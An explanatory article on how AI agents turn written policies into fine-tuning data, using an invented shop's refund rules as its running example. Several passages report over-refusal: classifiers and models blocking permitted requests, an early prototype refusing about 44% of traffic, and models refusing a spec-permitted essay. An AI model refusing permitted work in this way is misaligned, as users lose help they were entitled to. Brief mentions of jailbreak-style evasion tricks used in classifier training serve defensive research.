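# Fine-tuning data generated by AI agents from written policies, and how people review it

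## What it means to make training data from a written policy

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The first, much larger round of training teaches the model to continue almost any kind of text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a particular job or way of behaving, such as answering a company's customers or declining dangerous requests. The model learns whatever patterns the examples contain, so an organisation that wants a model to follow its rules needs examples that follow them.

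A policy is the set of written principles, rules or guidelines from which those examples are made, and it describes how the model should behave. Some policies fill a few lines, while the constitutions and model specs that AI companies publish are long and cover a whole model. People used to write the examples by hand, but language models now do much of that work. The data they produce is called synthetic data, which the researcher Nathan Lambert defines broadly in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* as any training data that comes in some part from another AI model. The model that writes the data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student.

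Take an invented shop that wants a chat assistant to answer refund requests. Its whole policy is three rules:

- The shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase to customers with a receipt.
- The shop gives no refunds on opened software.
- The shop always refunds faulty goods.

Most requests are easy, but some fall under two conflicting rules. Suppose a customer returns an opened computer game because the disc will not load. The software rule forbids a refund, the faulty-goods rule requires one, and the policy does not rank them. "Always" may suggest that the faulty-goods rule takes priority, but "no refunds" is just as absolute. A new employee would ask the manager, but a model with two thousand examples to write may just use one reading, and the student model will learn that reading even though the shop never chose it.

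### The kinds of data

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. Microsoft's *Prepare training data for fine-tuning* describes the usual record as system instructions, the user's prompt and the ideal reply. For the shop, one record might contain a refund request from a customer who bought a kettle 12 days ago and has the receipt, followed by a reply that approves the refund.

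A preference pair holds two replies to the same request and a label showing which is better. Such pairs suit questions with no single right answer; the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the examples of which poem is better and which tone is kinder. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, people ranked between four and nine replies at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K replies yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine replies give 36. The pairs train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score r. Training minimises −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises relative to the other's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce replies that score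 well.

Some fine-tuned models are classifiers, which sort text into categories instead of writing replies to customers. Companies use small classifiers as guardrails that screen an assistant's replies for breaches of a rule. Each training item for a guardrail is a piece of text with a label that records whether it breaks the rule. One of the guardrails in *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) enforces a rule that forbids an assistant to disclose the GPS coordinates of individual employees. Each of its training items is a dialogue labelled "compliant" or "non-compliant".

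The newest kind is a task with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring a response. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The hard rules require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, while engaging language is a softer principle. A judge scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The judge is a language model that scores or labels examples against instructions.

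### Why hand labelling is slow, costly and uneven

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The work produced an SFT dataset of about 13,000 prompts and rankings for another 33,000. Even with this preparation, the labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered that high for such a complex task, and it may be, but labellers choosing at random between two replies would agree about half the time.

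More careful preparation before labelling can remove some of the disagreement. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), ten professional annotators first labelled a pilot batch of about 50 items from each dataset. The researchers collected the annotators' questions, gave everyone the same answers and rewrote the guideline where it was ambiguous. Five annotators then independently labelled each of the 1,500 items in a dataset. The labelling cost $4,078 in all. A company can afford that once, but when the guideline changes, the old labels no longer match it. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues gave this as one reason to replace human labels with written principles, since a change of objective would no longer require a new round of human feedback.

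People also disagree most where agreement about a policy matters most. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, individual annotators matched the dataset's model-written labels 88.1% of the time on plain queries and 72.6% of the time on responses designed to fall close to a policy line. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports only moderate agreement on hate speech in TikTok content, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both studies concern subjects on which people's values differ. A shop's staff would surely agree more often about receipts, but they might not about the opened, faulty game.

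Model annotators are cheaper than human ones and somewhat more consistent. Lambert estimates that one preference label costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and under a cent from a model. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two model annotators gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the items in a safety dataset, and it cites earlier work in which humans disagreed more. Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb among practitioners that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. Forty tired contractors would misread the refund rules in different ways, and some of their errors would cancel out, whereas a single teacher model that misreads the software rule is likely to repeat the mistake throughout the dataset.

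### From human labels to data agents

Two papers in December 2022 showed how much of the writing a model could do. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with a pool of 175 hand-written tasks and the original GPT-3. At each step, their program prompted the model with eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, to generate new ones. It kept a new instruction only if its word overlap with every existing one was below a threshold. The pool grew to about 52,000 instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this output raised its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks by 33 percentage points, nearly matching an early InstructGPT.

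One of the authors checked 200 of the examples and found that only 54% were valid in every field and only 58% had correct answers. Training on the data still improved GPT-3, probably because even a wrong answer in the right form teaches a model to attempt the task. Errors do more harm in policy data, because an example in which the assistant refunds opened, working software teaches the student model to break the rule, even if the reply is well formed.

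Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published the same month, started from a written policy. Earlier methods had needed tens of thousands of human preference labels. Bai and colleagues replaced the labels for harm with about ten principles and kept human labels for helpfulness. The model criticised and revised its own replies under those principles, and a model also chose the better of two replies. Bai and colleagues also argued that a short list of principles that anyone can read is more transparent, because nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what they add up to. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) makes a similar complaint about public datasets, whose users often cannot tell which guidelines shaped the replies.

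Anthropic has since moved well beyond the 2022 method. It now combines example responses to difficult questions with reinforcement learning and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on model-written articles, stories and reports instead of conversations.

During 2025 and 2026, researchers began to let AI agents plan the dataset as well. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, trace their system back to Self-Instruct through 2025 methods in which an agent tried out tools before proposing a task. Their system also tests and rewrites the data it generates. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, give an agent a single example of a model's unsafe behaviour, and the agent then generates the data and runs the fine-tuning. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, let agents choose both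 the training method and the data. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. The agents' best methods beat the humans' best ideas on all seven problems that both attempted. However, the humans had no chance to revise their ideas, and each winning agent method was the best of about 150.

### What makes a process agentic

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents by what determines the next step. In a workflow, models and tools follow a path set beforehand in code. In an agent, the model directs its own steps and tool use, and it can stop to ask a person. A data agent is therefore a language model that plans, writes, tests and revises a dataset over many steps, using tools.

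By this test, Self-Instruct and the original Constitutional AI are both workflows. The number of models involved does not affect the classification. Mazza and Levi have several models debate each label and send failed examples back for revision, but a short algorithm sets the order of the steps and the maximum number of rounds. The agent of Zhang and colleagues makes more of the decisions. It chooses each new category of test queries based on how often the target model failed on every earlier category and how often it wrongly refused harmless requests. Some designs combine the two approaches, such as *ANDES* (2026), which packages data synthesis as a tool that an agent calls when it finds a weakness in the model it is training.

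Anthropic warns that agents cost more and can compound their own errors, and advises developers to use the simplest design that works. A fixed script may be enough for a policy with three refund rules. An agent is worth using when the policy is long, or when nobody can predict which cases the student model will get wrong.

### The stages from policy to release

Systems differ in detail and often loop back, but the work runs roughly in this order:

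1. Policy in. The organisation supplies the text, and a person or the agent splits it into separate rules.
2. Plan of cases. The agent lists the situations that the data must cover. Many should be contrast pairs: two similar requests that the policy treats differently, such as the return of a sealed copy of a program and of an opened one.
3. Examples and labels. The teacher writes requests and responses, or items and verdicts, for each case.
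4. Automatic checks. Scripts discard duplicates and malformed records, and judges compare what remains with the policy.
5. Human review. Data scientists and people who know the policy read some or all of the data. They measure judges and reviewers against a gold set, a small set of examples that experts have labelled with care.
6. Trial training. The team fine-tunes a model and gives it a held-out evaluation, a test on data that played no part in making, choosing or revising the training set. Part of the test should be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training examples in topic, format or situation.
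7. Release. The team approves a version of the dataset for the real training run.

Data is checked so heavily before training because a training run is a poor way to find individual bad examples. As *AutoDataBench* (2026) points out, buyers commission and pay for data one sample at a time, while a run uses a whole batch and returns one score for all of it. A low score does not show which samples were at fault. Careful reading can also miss a few problems, including model collapse (the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model-made data) and subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that do not mention it.

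### A commercial version

Seekr, a company that sells AI software to businesses, offers much of this sequence as a product, first called Principle Alignment and now called the AI-Ready Data Engine. Seekr's *Automation and Agents* lists the kinds of policy a customer might supply, from federal drug regulations to "a company's return policy".

Seekr's *Create instruction fine-tuning data* describes a procedure in which the customer uploads the documents and states a goal. The software converts the files to plain marked-up text, which the customer can correct before generation starts. The agent arranges the policy into a hierarchy and drafts a plan, with access to web search, calculators and other tools. It then generates questions people are likely to ask about the text, writes answers, and criticises and refines the resulting pairs. Seekr's *Alignment on FDA Regulations* gives an example based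 on the US rules on cosmetics, in which the agent plans to structure the document, link its sections, and write question-answer pairs until they cover every area.

Coverage is a weak test when the policy itself has a gap. A dataset could cover all three refund rules thoroughly and never include the case of the opened, faulty game. Linking sections might expose the conflict, but someone at the shop would still have to resolve it. Seekr's *What is Principle Alignment?* describes a role for that person, in which experts review the generated data, trace an answer to the passages that most influenced it, edit the question or the source text, and regenerate. But this review is optional. Seekr's *AI-ready data* states only that datasets "can be reviewed before use in training", and a customer using the interface described in Seekr's *AI-Ready Data* can go from uploaded files to a fine-tuning job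 without opening the dataset.

Seekr, the vendor, estimates that one training example costs $0.10 to $0.50 with its product and $2 to $3 by hand, and that the product cuts costs ninefold on average. It does not explain how it arrived at these estimates or say whether the lower figure includes the experts' time. That time could easily be the larger expense, because an expert paid $60 an hour who spends one minute on each pair adds $1 to its cost.

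## From policy text to a plan of cases

A teacher model that writes training examples straight from a policy's rules tends to repeat the same few situations. Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Without Data*, describe this as the usual result of asking a model for more examples like the ones in its prompt. For the shop, it would mean hundreds of examples of a customer with a receipt returning an unwanted kettle. A data agent can avoid this by listing the situations before writing the examples. The list is also short enough for the policy's owner to read.

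### Clauses, facts and cells

Rules meant for people leave a lot unstated. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study that tests company chatbots, gives the example of "do not give medical advice", which leaves out when the rule applies. The study's system rewrites every rule as a clause with three parts: the trigger is the condition for applying it, the scope is the part of the reply it governs, and the effect is what it requires or forbids. In the shop's software rule, the trigger is a request to return opened software, the scope is the refund, and the effect is a prohibition.

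Once the triggers are explicit, the agent can list the facts each clause depends on. The receipt rule depends on the date of purchase and the receipt. The software rule depends on whether the product is software and whether the customer has opened it, and the last rule depends on whether the product is faulty. These five yes/no facts give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or cells. The table groups the cells by outcome; "other goods" includes sealed software.

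| Situation | Cells | Outcome under the three rules |
|---|---|---|
| Opened software, faulty | 4 | Conflict: one rule forbids a refund and another requires it |
| Opened software, working, within 30 days and with a receipt | 1 | Conflict on paper: the receipt rule gives a refund and the software rule forbids it |
| Opened software, working, late or without a receipt | 3 | No refund |
| Other goods, faulty | 12 | Refund |
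| Other goods, working, within 30 days and with a receipt | 3 | Refund |
| Other goods, working, late or without a receipt | 9 | No rule applies, but the receipt rule implies a refusal |

The rules settle 18 cells. Nine more, such as a working kettle returned on day 40, fall under no rule. The policy never states that the shop refuses these customers, but a 30-day limit would be pointless if the shop did not. The cell for working, opened software with a recent receipt falls under two conflicting rules. The software rule must be an exception to the receipt rule, because otherwise it would never change the outcome for a working product. The agent can base its plan on these readings as long as it writes them down for the owner to confirm.

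The last four cells all involve the opened, faulty game. No such argument settles them, because whichever rule takes precedence, the other still applies to plenty of cases. The agent should leave these cells empty rather than guess. It should then fill all four by asking the shop whether a customer gets a refund on opened software that turns out to be faulty, and whether the date or the receipt matters.

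The grid can also reveal outcomes that are clear but possibly unintended. Read literally, "always refunds faulty goods" covers a kettle that breaks after six years and is returned without a receipt. The owner may want to know this before a model is trained on the policy.

A yes/no grid also simplifies the facts. A game that runs but often crashes may or may not count as faulty, and customers in a chat often leave facts out. If each of the five facts can be yes, no or unknown, the grid grows from 32 cells to 3⁵ = 243. In many of the new cells, the right reply is a question, such as whether the customer still has the receipt. These cases belong in the plan. When Liu and colleagues tested nine models, requests that required a preliminary step before the answer were the hardest type for seven of them.

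### When the grid is too large

Every extra yes/no fact doubles the grid, so a policy with 20 of them has more than a million cells. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the number down by crossing rules instead of facts. Its system, built at the software company SAP, extracts the rules from a policy document, keeps the five most important, and lists every set of them that a customer's request might challenge, which gives at most 32 sets. A model removes the logically impossible sets, and an agent searches the company's database for records that fit each of the rest. The method depends heavily on the extraction step. Abichandani and colleagues warn that a vague or informal policy may yield an incomplete set of rules, and any rule outside the top five gets no deliberate coverage.

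Testing each rule separately would take even less work, but it misses many of the errors. Liu and colleagues examined 1,000 real chatbot requests and found that 47.6% involved more than one policy. Errors were about three times as common in these requests as in the others. In a controlled test, five models mishandled 2.4–4.2% of requests that involved a single clause and 15.9–49.3% of requests that combined the same clauses. The combined requests were longer, but length does not seem to explain the gap, since the shortest quarter of them caused almost as many errors as the longest quarter.

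Liu and colleagues combine only clauses that could plausibly arise in one request and whose effects interact in one of four common ways, for example when one clause permits an answer and another restricts part of it. This produced 232 combinations from 882 rules across 30 invented companies. The system also records, for each planned request, what the reply must include and what it must avoid. Such a record is useful in any plan of cases, because a judge can check a reply against a short list instead of working out the combined effect of several rules each time.

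### Finding conflicts in long policies

A person can find the conflict among three rules by reading them. The published specs of AI companies run to many pages of principles, and few of their conflicts are as easy to see. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used generated scenarios to search for such conflicts. They started from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each of 150,000 random pairs of values, they had models write a user's request that forces an assistant to trade one value against the other. In two further versions of each request, the user leaned towards one side. After the researchers removed refusals and unfinished attempts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

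Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. For each of the two values in a scenario, a judge wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and placed the twelve replies on it. The disagreement score was the larger of the two standard deviations of those placements. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, over 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

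Models from different companies may disagree because the companies want different things, so a more telling test used five models that OpenAI trains to follow the same published spec. Three judges compared the models' replies with that spec. By majority vote, they found that all five models broke it in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. If five quite different replies all break the spec, there may be no reply that satisfies it. One cause was that the principle of assuming users have good intentions conflicted with the safety restrictions when a request could serve either research or harm. Refusing such a request broke the principle, and answering it broke the restrictions. The shop's assistant is in the same position when a customer returns the faulty game.

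The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern because the judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Counting a reply as a failure whenever any one judge objected would raise the 9.7% to 49.4%. Some of the disagreements were useful because they showed where the spec could be clearer. One judge accepted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution because nothing in it was false, while another rejected it because the omission sacrificed accuracy. Adding a sentence to the spec could resolve that disagreement.

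Looking for disagreement between models also misses cases in which they all make the same choice. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues considered this a breach of the spec's instruction to present any point on a spectrum of opinion, but the models' agreement had hidden it. Similarly, if five models all refused to refund the faulty game, their answers would not reveal that the policy's clauses conflict. An agent should therefore compare the clauses directly as well as polling models.

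### Measuring ambiguity and asking the owner

Some policies leave readers unsure even though they contain no contradiction. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures this by how much readers disagree about particular cases. Each rater judges whether the policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and the two answers combine into a number x between 0 (not permitted) and 1 (permitted). If x̄ is the average over all raters, the case's disagreement score is 4x̄(1 − x̄). Suppose ten people consider the opened, faulty game. If five would refund it and five would not, x̄ is 0.5 and the score is 1, the maximum. If nine would refund it, the score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. The policy's ambiguity is the average score over its cases.

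The result depends on having difficult cases, which Dong and colleagues generate by showing a model two versions of a policy and asking for situations that comply with one and violate the other. An agent could do this with two readings of the refund rules, and the faulty game would probably be among the first cases it produced. The raters can also be simulated. The researchers compared simulated raters with people only on university speech rules, where the two sets of scores correlated. When a model was asked to rate the ambiguity of the wording directly, it failed on policies the researchers had designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, so it seems better to test a policy on cases than to judge it by its phrasing.

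*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a system that uses disagreements between models to revise the policy. When models from different vendors label a conversation differently, the system traces the disagreement to a section of the policy and drafts an amendment rather than taking a vote. A person then accepts, changes or rejects the amendment. The models must come from different vendors because related models share biases and may agree for that reason alone.

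After enough repetitions, a paragraph becomes a long document. The definition of harassment, for example, is over 300 lines long. With paragraph-length definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 real conversations, depending on the models and the category. The detailed definitions reduced disagreement to below 3 per 1,000 for the strongest models, and by a factor of up to 57. GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, still disagreed far more often, so a long policy helps only if the model can follow it. Models can also agree on a meaning the owner didn't intend, so a person has to approve each amendment.

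### Contrast pairs and over-refusal

A plan that covers every prohibition can still produce an assistant that refuses permitted requests. Suppose the shop's dataset contains many refusals to refund opened software and hardly any other requests about software. The student can learn from these examples to refuse all software refunds, even when a customer has a sealed program and a receipt from yesterday. To prevent this, the plan needs permitted near-misses, which share most of their features with a forbidden case but have the opposite outcome.

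The grid makes contrast pairs easy to find, since they are any two cells that differ in one fact and have different outcomes. The 28 cells that have an answer form 17 such pairs. Nine differ in whether the product is faulty, three in the date and three in the receipt. Only one differs in whether the product is software, and only one in whether the customer has opened it. An agent that wrote the same number of examples for every pair would therefore cover the software rule least, even though that rule is the most likely to cause over-refusal. The agent should write extra examples for those last two pairs.

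For each scenario, *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) creates violating and compliant "seeds", each of which specifies an action and its key values. A violating seed breaks one selected rule, while a compliant seed satisfies every rule that applies. A model then turns each seed into a natural request. The system keeps training and test seeds separate, so a test case is never just a rewording of a training case.

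The best evidence on over-refusal comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) trained these classifiers on synthetic data from a constitution that lists forbidden and allowed classes of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden classes include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. A model without safety training wrote requests and replies for every class. Further steps translated and paraphrased them, and disguised them with known tricks for evading safeguards.

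An early prototype, which the researchers tuned to put stopping attacks above almost everything else, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and the guarded system blocked over 95% of attempted attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The two refusal figures are not directly comparable, because the later constitution covered only chemical weapons. With the original, broader constitution, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The researchers had also changed the decision thresholds and enlarged the dataset, so the longer list of allowed content accounts for only part of the improvement.

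In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed the synthetic data for the allowed classes but kept a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the allowed classes improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. Harmless examples can have this effect because the researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it would block few harmless requests. A classifier that confuses chemistry homework with weapons work needs a lenient threshold, which lets real attacks through. The pool of ordinary text did not make up for the missing classes, presumably because too little of it was close to the line between allowed and prohibited content.

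However, near-misses can be too similar to what the policy forbids. Sharma and colleagues left the "benign" examples out of their automated attack generator because many resembled the forbidden classes so closely that they added noise. A contrast pair is useful only when the policy clearly separates its two cases, so the opened, faulty game can't be used in one until the shop has decided how to treat it. The classifiers also had trouble with difficult subjects, wrongly flagging 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. In preliminary experiments, adding allowed classes for whatever an earlier version had over-refused and then retraining reduced the errors.

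*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor system reached a flag rate of 0.05% on real traffic. This result is weak evidence about data design, because the training data came from the same kind of process and the main changes were architectural. The new system reads each reply together with the request and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* suggests, though, that targeted examples at the boundary between allowed and disallowed content could improve accuracy further.

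A change to the policy text had a larger effect in August 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests diverted to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out benign uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Diversions of biology requests fell by about 85% in testing. Part of that drop came from a decision to allow more requests, since Anthropic had deliberately made the original restrictions too broad.

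Too few refusals cause the opposite error. Abichandani and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on datasets of equal size in which the customer's request challenged no rule, one rule, two rules or three. They scored each model's best attempt at customer-service tasks from 0 to 1. The weaker model scored 0.35 before training, 0.39 after training on requests that challenged no rule, 0.67 with one rule, 0.24 with two and 0.38 with three. The stronger model started at 0.89 and barely changed. Each benchmark had only 10 to 15 test tasks, so the scores are rough, but they suggest that an agent should cover each rule well on its own before devoting much of the dataset to combinations.

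### Varying the examples within a cell

Each cell still needs many examples that differ in the customer, the wording, the language and the difficulty, so that the student learns that these properties should not change the outcome. Covering every combination in every cell is impractical, because 2,000 examples spread over 28 cells come to about 71 per cell, while four properties with three values each make 81 combinations. The usual solution is to choose a value for each property at random and put the values in the teacher's prompt. Recording each example's cell number lets reviewers sample from every cell later.

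Golebiowski and colleagues at Distil Labs can set the length, topic, difficulty and class of each generated example. They estimate realistic proportions from 10 to 50 real examples and sample to match them. In their tests, adding more properties sometimes made the results worse, so by default they vary mainly the difficulty. Using 10,000 examples per task worked better than 5,000 and about as well as 15,000.

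Varying the wording has some of the clearest support. Sharma and colleagues found that applying more kinds of transformation to the training data, such as translation and paraphrase, generally improved their classifiers. They measured the trained model, whereas many studies of variety measure only the data.

Personas, which are short descriptions of invented people, are a common way to vary the user. *PersonaHate* (2026), a system that generates examples of hate speech for training detectors, chooses them by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the persona least like those already in the set, judged by distance between numerical representations of their text. Compared with random choice, this raised the average distance from a persona to its nearest neighbour from 0.312 to 0.415, although a wider spread alone does not make a detector better. A label such as "student activist" may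 also change the model's output very little. Dong and colleagues found that models given only a short identity produced a narrow range of judgments, so they had the model first write a paragraph about that person's values and concerns.

A taxonomy, or structured list of topics, makes the cases cover varied subjects. The 3,307 values in the stress test served this purpose, but they did not make every scenario distinct. Zhang and colleagues could say that at least 150,000 of the 300,000 scenarios in the varied subset differed in topic or in the opinion the user expressed. They also found that each generating model tended towards certain topics and had a recognisable style, so they divided the writing among three models.

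Real records and documents supply details that a model would otherwise invent, such as the shop's actual products, prices and order dates. Abichandani and colleagues check each task against the database and discard it if, for example, the order does not exist or the records would permit a refund that the assistant is supposed to deny. Training on their data raised average scores in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, though they note that their comparisons do not separate the effect of the database from that of the rest of the method. Where real records are private, a model can invent the record first. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) takes this approach, sampling a structured record and then writing a dialogue to match it, so no model has to extract the facts from the dialogue afterwards.

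*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's open-source tool for this work, in which the plan is a table. Some columns hold values drawn from distributions that the user sets, and others hold text that a model writes from those values. A person or an agent generates a small preview, revises the columns and repeats until the records look right. The full run then uses the same settings. By reading twenty examples at the preview stage, the shop's manager may catch a misreading of the policy before the teacher writes the other 1,980.

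## Writing and labelling the examples

Each line of the plan gives a situation and the outcome the policy requires, and the teacher model then turns it into text. For example, a customer bought a photo-editing program 12 days ago, has the receipt and has installed the program. It works, but the customer wants a refund because it is too complicated. If the shop's owner has confirmed that the software rule overrides the receipt rule, the right reply is a refusal, but a model that has not seen the policy cannot know that.

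### Prompting with the policy, then removing it

The simplest method is to put the shop's policy in the teacher's prompt, record the reply, and delete the policy from the record before training. The student is trained only on the customer's message and a reply that follows the policy. After enough of these records, it replies that way without the policy in its prompt.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) called this context distillation. A long prompt takes up limited space and computing time on every request, and training its effect into the model saves both. Training minimises D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X)), where p₀(X|C) is the original model's probability for a text X when the context C, such as a policy, is in its prompt, and p_θ(X) is the probability that the model in training gives X without C. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart two distributions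 are and is zero when they match.

Fine-tuning a model on the policy text itself has a different effect from putting that text in the prompt. If a prompt contains the numbers 1 to 63, a model will continue with 64. Fine-tuning on that list mainly makes the model more likely to produce such lists. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on three refund rules may get better at writing refund rules without getting better at answering customers.

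The teacher does not have to be a stronger model. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher and student start out as the same model and differ only in their inputs and the outputs they predict. The teacher might get extra instructions and work through a problem on a scratchpad, while the student learns to give the final answer directly. A small model could therefore write the shop's data for its own training, provided it applies the three rules correctly when they are in its prompt.

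OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) extends the method to models that reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI puts the relevant part of its safety specification in the system prompt, and the model writes reasoning that refers to it, then an answer. OpenAI then removes the specification and trains on both the reasoning and the answer, so the trained model learns the rules as well as how to behave. Constitutional AI, by contrast, uses its principles to shape the training labels but never shows them to the model being trained. For GPT-5, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) added an instruction to choose one of three kinds of reply: a full answer, high-level guidance that stays within the rules, or a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. A judge with access to the specification filtered out unsafe answers.

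Rules that a student has memorised are harder to change than rules it reads in its prompt. If the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, a student that has memorised the old period needs new training data. An agent should therefore delete only the parts of the policy that the finished assistant won't have in its prompt.

With a long policy, the teacher may need only the relevant part. For *STAR-1* (2025), a small safety dataset, GPT-4o sorted each request into one or more of eight categories. DeepSeek-R1 was then given the matching policy and wrote the reasoning and the answer. A sorting error would give the teacher the wrong rules. The shop's agent can avoid that risk because the plan already records which clauses apply to each case. For the photo editor, the agent would supply both the receipt rule and the software rule.

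### Letting the student write

A student trained on a teacher's finished replies never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In use, it continues from its own words, so one odd phrase can lead it into situations the data did not cover. Lambert explains this with a result from imitation learning. If a learner errs at a rate of ε per step on the teacher's examples, its total loss over L steps can grow as fast as εL². If the teacher instead corrects the learner's own attempts, the growth is closer to εL. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, since they do not make simple right-or-wrong moves.

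*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to prompts. The student answers without the extra context, and a teacher that has the context corrects the student's own text. On maths problems and text games, this method consistently beat training on the teacher's replies, including on out-of-distribution tasks. It is less convenient for reviewers because the student writes the examples during training, so there is no finished dataset to read beforehand.

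A policy that a model follows easily when prompted can still be hard to train into it. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used a constitution describing a moderate dislike of financial risk. They used a frozen copy of each model, with the constitution in its prompt, to train a student whose prompt did not include it. All four models followed the constitution when it was in the prompt. After training, the two Gemma students roughly matched their teachers, while the two Qwen students improved much less.

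In the constitution, statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than step-by-step procedures, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. These findings concern a general disposition, so they may not carry over to refund rules. But they suggest testing a small batch on the actual student model before generating the full dataset, even if every reply in the batch is correct.

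### Critique and revision

A model can revise its own reply when the first version breaks the policy. Bai and colleagues based the first stage of Constitutional AI on this idea. They began with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model generated the rest.

The model wrote a reply to each prompt. The program then prompted the model to criticise its reply under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the reply to address the criticism. The program repeated these steps until each prompt had four revisions. In one example, the model first recommended an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticised this as an invasion of privacy, and advised against it in the revision. The training records paired the original prompts with the revised replies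 and left out the critiques. Bai and colleagues also mixed in ordinary helpful replies so that the student would stay useful.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions raised the harmlessness score further, but the helpfulness score fell. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revisions were better than the original replies. Asking for a revision without a critique gave worse results in small models but made no noticeable difference in large ones. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. A reviewer should still be careful about treating a critique as the reason a reply changed.

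Drawing principles at random works when they all lead to the same judgment, as 16 overlapping instructions to avoid harm mostly do. It would be a mistake with the refund policy, whose clauses can conflict. Suppose the teacher correctly refuses to refund the photo editor, and the program then draws the receipt rule. A critic that sees only that rule would call the refusal an error, and its revision would wrongly approve the refund. The critic needs to see every clause that applies to the case and the owner's decision about which takes precedence.

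### One case, three records

The photo-editor case can become a response for SFT, a preference pair or a labelled item for a guardrail classifier.

| Record | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Response | "I bought this photo editor 12 days ago and have the receipt. I've installed it and it works, but it's too complicated. Can I get a refund?" | "I'm sorry it didn't suit you. We can't refund software once it has been opened, even within 30 days and with a receipt." |
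| Preference pair | The same message with two replies: the refusal above, and "You're within 30 days and have your receipt, so I've approved your refund." | The refusal is better |
| Classifier label | The same message followed by the reply that approves the refund | Non-compliant: software rule |

The two replies in the pair are similar in politeness and length, so they differ mainly in the refund decision. If the better reply were always much longer, the reward model could learn to reward length. The classifier also needs the other half of the contrast pair, in which the customer has a sealed program and the reply correctly approves the refund.

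### How a judge chooses between two replies

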